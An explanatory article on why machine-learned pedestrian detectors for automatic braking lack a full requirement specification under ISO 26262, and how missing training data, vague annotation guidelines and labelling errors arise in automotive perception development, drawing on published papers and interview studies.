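# Missing training data, labelling errors and absent specifications in machine-learned perception

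## How do safety engineers normally specify software, and how is perception learned?

A perception component is software that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". Most newer ones are machine-learned. Developers collect example images, people label what the software should find in them, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its output resembles the labels. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. For other safety-related software, engineers usually first write a requirement specification, which states what the component must do, and then check the finished code against it.

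Where no such specification exists, training examples have to take its place. Some situations are missing from the training data, and some labels are wrong. How far anyone can rely on the perception component depends on the extent of both problems. Most of the evidence comes from road vehicles, where automatic braking often combines specified software with learned perception.

### From a hazard to a tested line of code

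Take a simple automatic brake: the car brakes by itself when something stands less than 10 metres ahead. (Production systems tend to work with the time left before impact. A fixed distance is easier to follow, and the figures in this example are invented.)

The main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the standard covers hazards that arise when these electronics malfunction. Engineers therefore start by listing the hazards. For the brake, these include failing to act when an obstacle is close and acting at full force on an empty motorway. Engineers rate each hazard by severity, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and by controllability (whether the people involved could still avert the harm).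 Together, the ratings determine the hazard's class, according to *ISO 26262*, a guide from the software vendor itemis. The lowest class is QM, for quality management, where ordinary quality control is enough. Above it are four automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest.

The engineers set a safety goal for each hazard. This is a top-level requirement on the whole vehicle, such as that the car shall brake for an obstacle in its path. They refine the goal into functional requirements, which leave the technology open, then into technical requirements, which settle matters such as the sensor and the time budget, and finally into hardware and software requirements. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the hazard it derives from. The resulting software requirements are specific enough for a programmer to implement: "The braking controller shall request full braking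 if an obstacle is closer than 10 metres." Even for a conventional hydraulic braking system, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, needed a 147-page report to get from hazard analysis to safety requirements and possible test scenarios.

The ASIL determines how much care the software gets. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 methods in the software part of the standard, from coding rules to types of test, and how strongly each is recommended depends on the level. For example, in a table of error-handling methods reproduced by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, the standard makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy at ASIL A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D. These recommendations rest on an assumption that matters a good deal for machine learning, which is that the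 remaining risk is acceptable if engineers develop the software with the prescribed degree of rigour. They do not measure the software's error rate and push it below a limit.

Engineers draw the process as a V, and ISO uses this V-model as its reference. The left arm runs down from the safety goal through the layers of requirements to the design and the code. The right arm runs back up through tests of single units, then of combined units, then of the complete software and the car. Each test has a counterpart on the left arm, from which the tester takes the expected result. For the sentence above, a tester would pick cases around the 10-metre limit. The controller must request braking at 9.9 metres, but not at 10.1 metres or at exactly 10 metres, because neither distance is "closer" than 10 metres.

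Verification checks a product against its stated requirements, while validation checks that the safety goals are adequate and that the car achieves them. The brake shows why engineers need both. A car that decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, a fair value on dry asphalt, needs 4.3 metres to stop from 30 km/h, plus 0.8 metres for a delay of 0.1 seconds, so it stops within 10 metres. From 50 km/h it needs 12.1 metres plus 1.4, so it hits the obstacle even though the code has passed every test, because the requirement is wrong.

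One repair is to lengthen the distance. Another is to restrict the function to speeds up to 40 km/h on dry roads, where the car stops in 8.8 metres. This narrows the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which developers intend a system to work, such as road types, weather and light. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses an older formula for this dependence on conditions: D, S ⊨ R. Given the assumptions D about the surroundings, software that meets the specification S will satisfy the requirement R. In the example, R is "no collision", S is the 10-metre rule, and the dry road is part of D. On a wet road, where the car decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 13.5 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so R fails even though the software still meets S.

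The results go into a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case depends on traceability, which means that an assessor can start at the line of code that compares a distance with 10, follow it up through the requirements to the safety goal and the hazard, and then go back down to the test that covers the line. The safety case must also include an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough, and testing cannot provide that argument.

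### Informal, semi-formal and formal requirements

Most requirements are written in ordinary language, which *The role of formalism in system requirements (full version)* (Bruel, Ebersold and colleagues, 2019) describes as easy to understand but imprecise. ISO 26262 distinguishes three grades of notation. An informal notation lacks a complete syntax, the set of rules for what one may write. A semi-formal notation, usually illustrated by the diagrams of the Unified Modeling Language, has a complete syntax, but its semantics, the rules for what a sentence or diagram means, may be incomplete. A formal notation, such as a mathematical formula, has complete syntax and semantics. According to itemis, the standard highly recommends semi-formal methods for specification and software architecture from ASIL C upward.

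Structured sentences are a cheap way to get there. The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Alistair Mavin developed, consists of five sentence templates with fixed keywords. In EARS the braking requirement could read:

> WHILE the car is moving forward faster than 5 km/h, WHEN the measured distance to the nearest obstacle ahead falls below 10 m, the braking controller SHALL request full braking within 0.1 s.
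>
> IF the distance sensor gives no valid reading for 0.2 s, THEN the braking controller SHALL switch automatic braking off and warn the driver.

The plain version had nothing like the second sentence. EARS reserves the keyword IF for unwanted conditions, so an engineer working through the templates has to ask what happens when the sensor fails. According to *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2021), the strength of EARS lies more in such questions than in the syntax.

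The requirement is still ambiguous. If the car has parked 8 metres behind a van and now sets off, the distance never "falls below" 10 metres, because it was already below 10 metres. Two careful engineers could disagree about whether the brake should act. A formula removes the ambiguity: at every time t, if v(t) > 5 km/h and d(t) < 10 m, then b(u) = full for some u between t and t + 0.1 s, where v is the speed, d the distance and b the braking request. Under this formula, the brake acts. Whether the car should behave this way in a traffic jam is, again, a question for validation.

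### From recorded images to a pedestrian detector

The controller gets the distance from another component, which can also be ordinary software if it only has to detect obstacles of any kind. Salay and Czarnecki consider "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precise enough to program, using radar or lidar (laser ranging) and signal processing. They do not consider "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" precise enough, because of the concept of a pedestrian itself. Bennaceur and colleagues accordingly build their example system from a learned pedestrian detector and a braking controller with fixed, programmed logic.

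Work on the detector begins with cars recording video on the road for weeks or months. Developers pick still images from the footage. Annotators then draw a tight rectangle (a bounding box) around each person in the images and assign it a class, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The box and class together make up a label.

The developers then divide the labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network and the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or which of several networks to keep. (This use of "validation" is unrelated to validation in the V-model.) They do not use the test set until the end, so that the final score comes from images that were not used for training or for those choices. Careful developers divide by whole drives rather than by single images, since two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture.

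Training on inputs with known answers is called supervised learning. The network f has a large number of adjustable values, written together as θ. For each image x the network outputs boxes with scores, and a loss function L expresses as a single number how far this output lies from the labels y. The training program looks for the θ that makes the average loss over all N images small:

(1/N) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

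Training shifts the network's values in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A common loss for the class is the negative logarithm of the score the network gives the labelled answer. The loss is 0.11 if the network gives a labelled pedestrian a score of 0.9, and 2.3 if the score is 0.1. Training uses no definition of a pedestrian, so the network learns what to treat as one from the labels.

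To test the detector, developers compare its boxes with the annotators' boxes. The two almost never match to the pixel, so developers allow some tolerance. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The overlap is 3,000 square pixels and the total area is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a match under the usual threshold of 0.5. If the shift is 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33, and developers count both a miss and a false alarm for the same person.

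The score that comes with each box is its confidence, and the developers choose a confidence threshold below which the system discards the box. From the boxes that remain they calculate two figures. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a label. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the rest. In practice "real objects" means labelled objects, since the labels are all that the tester has. For an invented test set with 1,000 labelled pedestrians the figures might look like this:

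| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | Boxes that match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,400 | 960 | 69% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 900 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 820 | 810 | 99% | 81% |

The automatic brake's two hazards appear again in this table. A low threshold makes the car brake for shadows and signposts, and a high one makes it miss people. Once the developers have chosen a threshold, they freeze the network and install it in the car. The network then processes camera images one after another and sends each box above the threshold, with an estimated distance, to the braking controller.

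### A sentence on one side, more examples on the other

Both components undergo a finite number of tests, but their expected results come from different sources. Anyone can use the condition "closer than 10 metres" to work out the right answer for 3.217 metres, even if no tester ever tried that distance. Salay and Czarnecki value specifications because they cover a potentially infinite set of cases in this way. For the detector, a new image has no right answer until a person labels it. A recall of 90% is a measurement on 1,000 particular pedestrians, and it applies to the next thousand only as far as they resemble the first. Salay and colleagues point out that the error rate in operation may differ even from a good estimate. Success on the training images is even weaker evidence, because the training program fitted the network to those images.

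Salay and Czarnecki weighted ISO's verification and testing methods by how strongly ISO recommends them. They found that without a specification, about half of each group cannot be used, even if engineers can read the implementation. If there is a specification but engineers cannot read the implementation, as with a neural network, nearly all the testing methods can still be used, but about three quarters of the verification methods cannot.

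So the labelled examples have to be used both to train the network and to judge its performance. They can have two problems with similar names, missing data and missing labels. Data is missing when a kind of situation that occurs in use is absent from the training set, or too rare in it for the network to learn. For example, a fleet that records from May to September will have no images of pedestrians in snowstorms. A missing label means that no annotator marked an object that is visible in an image, such as a woman half hidden behind a parked van. Other labelling errors include wrong classes, misplaced boxes and labels for objects that are not there.

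Missing data leaves a term out of the sum above, while a missing label gives a term the wrong y. Training on summer images doesn't teach the network about snowstorms, so its output in a snowstorm depends on what happens to carry over. Training on the image with the van pushes the woman's score towards zero at each step, because an unmarked spot normally counts as background. The lack of snow doesn't change the test score if the test images come from the same summer drives, but if the woman has no label in a test image, detecting her counts as a false alarm.

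Missing training data requires new recordings, such as winter drives, while labelling errors require rechecking existing images. It is not always obvious which remedy is needed. When a detector overlooks wheelchair users, the recordings may contain none, or they may contain hundreds whom the annotators left unmarked because their instructions said "persons on foot". In the second case, recording more data and labelling it under the same instructions only adds more wrong examples.

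## Why can "detect every pedestrian" not be fully specified?

Salay and Czarnecki define a complete specification as one that allows exactly one output for every permitted input. A pedestrian detector's inputs are camera images, so someone would have to write a rule that separates all images with a pedestrian from all images without one.

In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch explained in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* why nobody can fully specify object recognition in general. They wrote that anti-lock brakes and stability control rest on physical models of the car that are complete enough to yield a full technical specification. A system that reacts to other road users has to sort objects into classes, and no one can describe all existing objects. Developers have only samples, and the paper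 calls a model based on them "underspecified".

Earlier work used cars, drinks cans and gully covers to argue that some categories cannot be fully specified. Five years later, Salay and colleagues applied the argument to pedestrians, added a reason from psychology, and used a stronger term, "inherently unspecifiable". The difficulty comes from the task rather than from neural networks, so a programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would lack the same specification. According to Salay and Czarnecki, this is one reason why developers turned to machine learning.

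### Conditions that almost define a pedestrian

Cars operate in a human world, so they have to recognise human categories. Salay and colleagues cite a 2006 psychology paper by Rouder and Ratcliff as evidence that rules capture such categories only in part, and that people also need examples. The rules they mean are necessary conditions, which every pedestrian meets, and sufficient conditions, which only pedestrians meet. A full definition would be a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

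Salay and Czarnecki give one sufficient and one necessary condition for being a pedestrian. The sufficient condition is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and standing upright. A person who sits in a wheelchair, has lost an arm or stands with their head hidden behind a sign does not meet this condition but is still a pedestrian. The necessary condition is being less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. (In the earlier paper the limit was 9 feet.) A man crouching to tie his shoelace and a dustbin both meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so the two conditions do not determine whether either is a pedestrian.

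Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that even these conditions hold only "with high likelihood". A shop-window dummy meets the sufficient condition, and a street performer on stilts fails the necessary one. They suggest a contextual rule that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, which excludes a dummy in the window but not one that a shopkeeper has put out on the pavement.

A developer can rule that someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian and someone riding it does not. Such rulings help with borderline cases, but they all rely on the word "someone", and a camera does not measure whether an object is a person. People are also somewhat inconsistent in applying their own categories. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart,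 and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Web page topics are vaguer than pedestrians, so agreement is probably higher for street scenes.

### Legs, arms and pixels

Salay and Czarnecki also write their sufficient condition in first-order logic, a formal language for objects and their properties. Slightly shortened, an image meets the condition if it contains parts l, l′, t, a, a′ and h such that

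Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ a ≠ a′ ∧ Head(h)

and the parts are connected. (The sign ∧ means "and".) The notation is as strict as anyone could wish, yet nobody can apply the formula to an image. A digital image is a grid of numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue, and the formula contains no rule for which numbers make up a leg. The leg may be in jeans or under a long coat, and at some distance it is only ten pixels high. An engineer who defines it by thigh, knee, shin and foot has four new words to define.

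Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a similar problem in cognitive science. Each term used to define a pedestrian refers to further terms, and none of them is ever defined by sensor data. "Closer than 10 metres", by contrast, can be defined that way. A lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of light, so an object is closer than 10 metres if its echo returns in less than 67 nanoseconds.

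Salay and Czarnecki propose a specification language that is closer to images than logic is. An engineer could describe the human body as a jointed wire-frame figure, and a program could then check how well the figure fits the pixels. Researchers have detected pedestrians successfully with a method of this type, the deformable part model. But the engineer supplies only a starting figure, and the link between the figure and the pixels, where the formula failed, again comes partly from training examples. Salay and Czarnecki still count the result as a specification because people can read it.

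### What a finite set of examples leaves open

Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the problem with samples by fitting a straight line to points that come from a sine curve. To use invented numbers, suppose the true relation is y = sin x and the developers have measured it at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The line y = x misses these four points by less than 0.005, but at x = 3 it gives 3, while the true value is 0.14.

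A more flexible function does not solve the problem. The function

y = sin x + c · x (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2)(x − 0.3)

passes exactly through all four points, whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at each of them. With c = 5 it gives 3.36 at x = 1, where the sine is 0.84. The statement "y = sin x" settles the value at every x, while infinitely many functions agree with the four samples.

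Developers of a pedestrian detector have many training samples, but far more inputs are possible. A patch of 40 by 100 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, can take 256^12,000 different forms, a number with 28,899 digits. Most of these are noise that no camera will ever record. Trained networks work well enough on new images to be useful, but the training set does not guarantee this. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that even thousands of hours of classified driving video contain only a very small part of all driving situations, and that nothing is specified for the others. Salay and colleagues note that training can also produce different networks from the same data.

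Training does not count as verification, even though it repeatedly checks the network's output against the labels. Verification needs a requirement that does not depend on the product, but training fits the network to the labels, so the two agree "by construction", as both groups put it. A program that stored every training image with its label, and answered "no pedestrian" to everything else, would score perfectly on the training set but miss every pedestrian on the road. Real networks can come close to this. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, recall that deep networks easily fit training data with random labels, where there is nothing to learn.

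A separate test set avoids the circularity, but it too gives expected results for only a finite number of samples. Tests further down the V-model do not help much either. ISO 26262 asks for code coverage, meaning that tests must exercise all parts of the code, which for a neural network leads to testing single neurons. Spanfelner and colleagues remark that such tests show that neurons behave like neurons, but not whether the safety goals are met. Their drawing of the V-model has a gap in the left arm. The safety requirements above the gap concern this particular car and its hazards, while the software requirements below it describe a general-purpose learning program that could also be trained for an unrelated task, such as sorting fruit.

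### Obstacles instead of pedestrians

Salay and Czarnecki conclude that before developers train a network for a safety requirement, they should assess whether ordinary programming would do, and if so, they must use it. Of their two 10-metre requirements, ordinary programming would do for the one about obstacles but not for the one about pedestrians. The obstacle requirement is also stronger, since a component that finds all obstacles also finds all pedestrians. That is enough for a car that only has to avoid people, but if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it needs to know which one is a person.

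"Obstacle" may be no better grounded than "leg". Spanfelner and colleagues, on whose work the argument builds, treat it as another term that needs a definition. They start from the safety goal that the car must not brake hard without reason and refine it into a requirement not to brake when the system detects no obstacle. Somebody then has to define "obstacle" as an object with a certain trajectory, and then define "object". Their example is a radar-based emergency brake, which may mistake a coke can or a gully cover for a car because the radar does not measure height. A better sensor would remove this particular confusion, but they respond with the example of the dummy cars that developers use in trials, which look like real cars to the sensor but do no damage in a collision.

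A geometric definition can be fully specified, but it can make the car drive badly. Suppose an obstacle is any surface in the car's path that returns an echo from more than 20 centimetres above the road. Height, path and distance are measurable, so there is a right answer for every set of readings, including those that no tester has tried. But a car that follows this definition will brake for a drifting plastic bag and drive into an open manhole. Salay and Czarnecki accept the stricter requirement only where it "still provides acceptable functionality". It may do so for a shuttle at walking pace, but on a motorway needless full braking is itself a hazard, because the cars behind may run into the braking car.

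A specification can be complete and still be wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of airbags, for which engineers commonly define an accident as an acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. This rule covers every possible reading. But in a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole had caused the same acceleration, and the airbag went off and led to an accident. Spanfelner and colleagues still see an advantage in the complete rule, because engineers can analyse it before they build anything and estimate where it will fail. They cannot do this for a set of samples, even in theory.

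The surroundings make both requirements harder to specify. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that nobody can define an operational design domain completely, because anything physically possible can happen in it. For example, designers of a motorway function might overlook cyclists because the law bans them from motorways. This is a gap in the assumptions D in the formula D, S ⊨ R, and it affects a programmed obstacle detector as much as a learned pedestrian detector. Salay and Czarnecki's contrast therefore holds only for the specification S. Engineers can write a complete specification for obstacles if they accept a crude definition, but they cannot write one for pedestrians.

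### Putting a number on the loss

Salay and Czarnecki's estimate of how many ISO 26262 methods engineers lose without a specification, or without a readable implementation, rests on a score for each ASIL a:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods m of one type, either verification or testing. R is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. C is 1 if the method remains usable under the condition in question, and 0 if it does not. Suppose a level has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and only one of the highly recommended ones remains usable. The score is then 2/5, or 0.4. These are the averages over the four ASILs, with standard deviations in brackets:

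| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 (0.0) | 0.52 (0.03) |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.01) |

Testing is harder without a specification, partly because several testing methods derive test cases from requirements. An unreadable implementation is a bigger problem for verification because it rules out inspections and walk-throughs, in which people read through the code. A readable implementation is useful even without a specification. The argument is that everybody is an expert on recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer would notice bad logic in a detector.

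The scores depend on several choices. The weights of 1 and 2 reflect how strongly the standard recommends a method, not how many faults it finds. Each method is rated either usable or not, whereas the earlier paper had a middle category for methods that engineers could adapt to machine learning, such as the walk-through. The 2018 report does not give the verdict on each method, so readers cannot recalculate the scores. The report counts only 15 methods in the standard for verifying architecture and software units, so changing a single verdict could shift the verification score by several hundredths. The analysis covers the 2011 edition of the standard.

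A usable method may still have very little value. Tests of single neurons are an example, so the 0.97 looks better than it is.

Neither row describes the pedestrian detector, which has no specification and no readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for this case, but the two rows limit what it could be. Any method that works when both are missing also works when only one is, so the score is at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. If every method that works when either one is missing also works when both are, at least 0.49 of the testing methods still work (0.52 + 0.97 − 1). Under the same assumption, the verification score could be zero.

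### Can the data be the specification?

Kuwajima and his co-authors, who work for the car supplier DENSO, want to treat test data as the requirement specification and training data as the design specification. They present this as a hypothetical process. When developers divide one body of data, as they usually do, the test data resemble the training data, and nobody knows how well either resembles actual use. Under the proposal, customer and developer would first agree on the conditions of use and the performance in each, and would then collect test data to match. Kuwajima and colleagues give an example with invented figures:

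| Condition | Share of test data | Target for pedestrians | Target for vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rain, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rain, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

Each target is the share that the component must classify correctly. If pedestrians are spread over the four conditions in the same way as the data, their overall target is 88%.

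This partly answers the finiteness objection. The table describes a population of images, including ones nobody has taken yet, and the test set is a sample from it. But the targets are averages, so a component that fails on every wheelchair user can meet all of them if wheelchair users are rare enough. The table also does not give the right answer for any single new image. The authors do not claim to have closed this gap. They write that methods for defining when test data are complete still have to be found, and they list a "lack of requirements specification" among the characteristics of machine-learned models. The other half of the proposal is weaker. They know of no accepted process for designing training data, and a design specification that can lead to a different network on each run leaves much unspecified.

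*Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) summarises a similar position held by the software engineer Daniel Berry. For him, the requirement specification of a learned system consists of the measures used to evaluate it, the criteria for acceptable values, and information about the context behind those criteria. The DENSO table would be a small specification of this type, and it is just as statistical.

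According to the same work, Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University instead regards the trained model as a specification that a program has derived from data. *SE4AI Requirements and Risks*, a set of course slides by El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020), expresses the idea as "Machine learning is like requirements engineering". A learning program may have no bugs and still produce a detector that overlooks people, just as the brake worked exactly as specified and the vehicle still hit the obstacle at 50 km/h. In both cases the implementation correctly follows a wrong specification, which makes this a problem of validation.

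On this view, the detector does have a complete specification, because the network gives exactly one output for every possible image. The finiteness objection then applies to validation, which has to establish whether this is the specification people wanted. People can read and discuss a written requirement, but they can't read a neural network's parameters in that way, so they have to test the network on a finite number of images. The comparison is still useful because it directs attention to the assumptions behind the data, which a requirements engineer would write down. Bennaceur and colleagues note that learned behaviour depends on assumptions about the training distribution and the operating environment that usually remain implicit.

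The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, and neither has a rule that gives the right answer for every image. Salay and colleagues grant that developers can state the high-level requirement to identify pedestrians, trace it to the hazards, and write detailed requirements for the data. Salay and Czarnecki ask for such data requirements and the strongest partial specification that the developers can find. Spanfelner and colleagues call the sample data a partial specification.

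More recent work has not produced a full specification either. Shahbeigi and Hawkins still describe "pedestrian" as inherently unspecifiable. One of their reasons, that machine-learned components are non-deterministic, is doubtful, because a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output each time it processes the same image. The randomness is in the training, and the grounding problem would remain even if training were perfectly repeatable.

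Spanfelner and colleagues concluded in 2012 that carmakers would have to accept that safety goals will sometimes be violated, set a numerical limit on the rate, and run enough tests to show that the car stays below it. ISO 26262 already treated random hardware failures this way. They wrote that there were enough data to support the failure rates for hardware, but no commonly accepted data for recognition errors.

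## What do developers use in place of a specification, and how does that lead to labelling errors?

A perception team without a full specification uses several partial documents to tell colleagues, suppliers and annotators what it wants: a description of the data to collect, guidelines for the annotators, a description of the ODD, target scores and lists of driving scenarios. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg conducted four sets of interviews on how developers work with these documents. Most of the interviewees worked in the European car industry, so practice elsewhere may differ.

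The oldest set of interviews is reported in *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023). The researchers held seven group interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company, then discussed the results with 25 people at a workshop. *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues) extends *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023). All three papers use the same seven interviews, so they count as one piece of evidence. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) conducted a separate study, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, in which they interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for cars or telecommunications, two of them academics.

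### Word documents, scenarios and target scores

An engineer in the group interviews said that customers usually provide very abstract requirements, such as to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". The engineer breaks these down until each component has a requirement that it can meet. For a learned component, much of this work produces a description of data. Another member of the same group described Word documents that state how much data the team needs and how it should be distributed.

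Such a document is hard to fill in. One of the ten people in the separate study was required to collect data under varying weather conditions but did not know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Six of the ten said they lacked requirements on variety or criteria for when a data set is complete. Heyn and colleagues write that without these, teams select data by "grown habits" that nobody has properly documented. The DENSO table specifies 10% for rainy nights, which would settle the question about rain, but somebody still has to choose that percentage. Variety within a class is even harder to measure. An interviewee from the annotation company wanted to know how to measure whether a data set has enough variety of children, not just enough children.

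Some teams use the network's results to decide what data to collect. They annotate a first batch, train a network, check the accuracy for each class and ask the data selection team for more examples of the weak classes. This works for classes the team has already named, but if nobody has put wheelchair users on the list, the statistics will not show that the network misses them.

The ODD should come before the data, since it determines what the data must contain, but in practice it often comes later. A system safety engineer told Heyn and colleagues that the engineer's team looks for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and adds limitations to the function until the remaining risk is acceptable. The team calls these limitations the ODD. The researchers in the ten-person study also found that the ODD depends on the available data. Engineers also narrowed the ODD of the simple automatic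 brake, to dry roads and 40 km/h, but they could calculate the limit from the braking distance. With a learned component, they have to find the limits by trial, and they find only those that their test data reveal.

Habibullah and colleagues found that practitioners have difficulty writing requirements in advance and often rely on scenarios and operational design domains (ODDs) instead. They run catalogues of scenarios and track key figures. In one scenario, a child might run out between two parked cars at dusk in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The expected result is clearly that the car stops, but the scenario does not help an annotator decide whether a child on a toy tractor is a pedestrian.

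The target scores often have no firm basis either. A supplier in the group interviews said that carmakers press for better-defined quality metrics and that suppliers struggle to come up with any. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) quotes a machine learning engineer whose main requirement is that a more important gain elsewhere justifies any loss of performance. This requirement compares a network with its predecessor and sets no limit on how many pedestrians either may miss.

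Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. (They count 13 companies, but their table of interviewees lists 11.) They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date and that cause extra work later. One form is "semantic drift", in which the written requirements no longer match what the software does. For example, a network that used to locate pedestrians may now also predict where they will walk, although nobody has written down how accurate the prediction must be. This is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. The interviewees quoted on this point describe how perception software has changed but give no example of a document that fell behind, and Saeeda and Abraham did not measure how much debt there is or how much extra work it causes.

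### A person on a scooter

The newest detailed evidence on annotation comes from 19 interviews with 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) uses these interviews to classify annotation errors. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) covers the requirements behind the annotations. The two papers print the same table of participants, so neither independently confirms the other.

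One interviewee, a university researcher, reported uncertainty over whether a person on a scooter should be annotated as relevant. The researcher said that the guidelines did not strictly define which pedestrians are "relevant", and that instructions from carmakers are often incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. This is one person's account, but people from companies describe single stages of the same route from carmaker to annotator, and together their accounts suggest how the question about the scooter could be passed along it.

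The carmaker asks for a system that misses no pedestrian. Nobody mentions people on scooters, because everyone assumes the car must not hit them. The supplier writes or adopts a list of classes, with "pedestrian", "cyclist" and several types of vehicle. Existing lists can fit badly. One interviewee's team used a list from the United States that had no trams. The annotation company receives the list with the client's guidelines and often revises them. A perception expert at such a company wanted simpler guidelines because annotators "should not have to read 140 pages".

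The annotator then sees a woman standing on an electric scooter, upright like a pedestrian but moving at the speed of a cyclist. The annotator could defend "pedestrian", "cyclist" or no label at all under the list. They may have a fixed time for the image (Heyn and colleagues give the example of 20 seconds) and may not know that the images are for an emergency brake. A machine learning expert at a supplier said that annotators had told the team they could do better if they knew what the labels were for. The annotator may also be unsure whether to guess or to mark the object as unclear, and a supervisor who reads the guidelines differently may later change the label.

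The word "relevant" causes a different difficulty, because a pedestrian's relevance depends on the car's speed, which a still image does not show. With the braking figures used earlier, a car needs 13.5 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 51 metres from 100 km/h, so a pedestrian 40 metres ahead is within the stopping distance only at the higher speed. Annotators told to label relevant pedestrians must therefore make a decision that belongs to the designers of the brake, without the information those designers have.

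An interviewee in the group interviews said that the same type of object has one class in one image and another in the next, because hundreds of annotators have interpreted the specification differently. This person considered inconsistent classes a bigger problem than boxes that are two pixels off. Workshop participants also rated consistency as the most pressing annotation problem and gave no votes to pixel precision. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because consistency received five of the 31 votes (16%) and several other topics received four.

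Guidelines also change during a project. Suppose the annotation company delivers 1,000 images a week for ten weeks, and after the sixth week the supplier decides that people on scooters should be a separate class. Unless someone relabels the first 6,000 images, the data set will contain two definitions. Interviewees described returning finished batches for correction, and one from a supplier could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. Saeeda and colleagues report both that companies keep traceable guidelines under version control and that version control is absent and requirements are "mostly an ad hoc process", presumably because companies differ.

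### Eighteen types of error

Saeeda and colleagues sort annotation errors into three categories: completeness (whether the data contain everything necessary), accuracy (whether a label matches reality) and consistency (whether different annotators or tools would label the same thing in the same way). They drew up 64 candidate errors from the transcripts, dropped those mentioned three times or fewer, and merged and refined the rest into 18 types, of which six concern completeness, five accuracy and seven consistency. The selection reflects how often experts mentioned an error, not how often it occurs in a data set.

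Many of the 18 error types are causes of wrong labels rather than wrong labels themselves. "Insufficient guidance" is listed under accuracy and "ambiguous instructions" under consistency, although an unclear guideline can cause both kinds of error. There is no separate type for a pedestrian the annotator left unmarked, even though the paper's background section gives missing objects as an example of incompleteness. Omitted edge cases and selection bias are partly problems of missing data.

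For each type, Saeeda and colleagues list causes. These make it possible to separate the errors that come from a missing requirement from those that have other origins:

| Main origin, judging by the listed causes | Error types |
|---|---|
| Missing or unclear requirement | Omitted edge cases; selection bias; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; ambiguous instructions; annotators who do not know the purpose; misaligned hand-offs; lack of common standards |
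| Missing requirement or plain slip | Omitted attributes; wrong class; bounding-box errors; disagreement between annotators |
| Checking, equipment, data protection or human bias | Missing feedback loop; limited review and logging; unsynchronised sensors; misalignment between sensor types; privacy omissions; bias-driven errors |

The middle row contains most of what a developer would see as wrong labels. Some are slips, such as typing "truck" for an obvious car, which the annotator will correct on seeing the image again. Others come from gaps in the guidelines. For example, if the guidelines do not define the boundary between vans and trucks, an annotator who labels a large van as a truck will defend the label. More time and a second look reduce slips, but they do not help with the van, because somebody has to decide where the boundary is.

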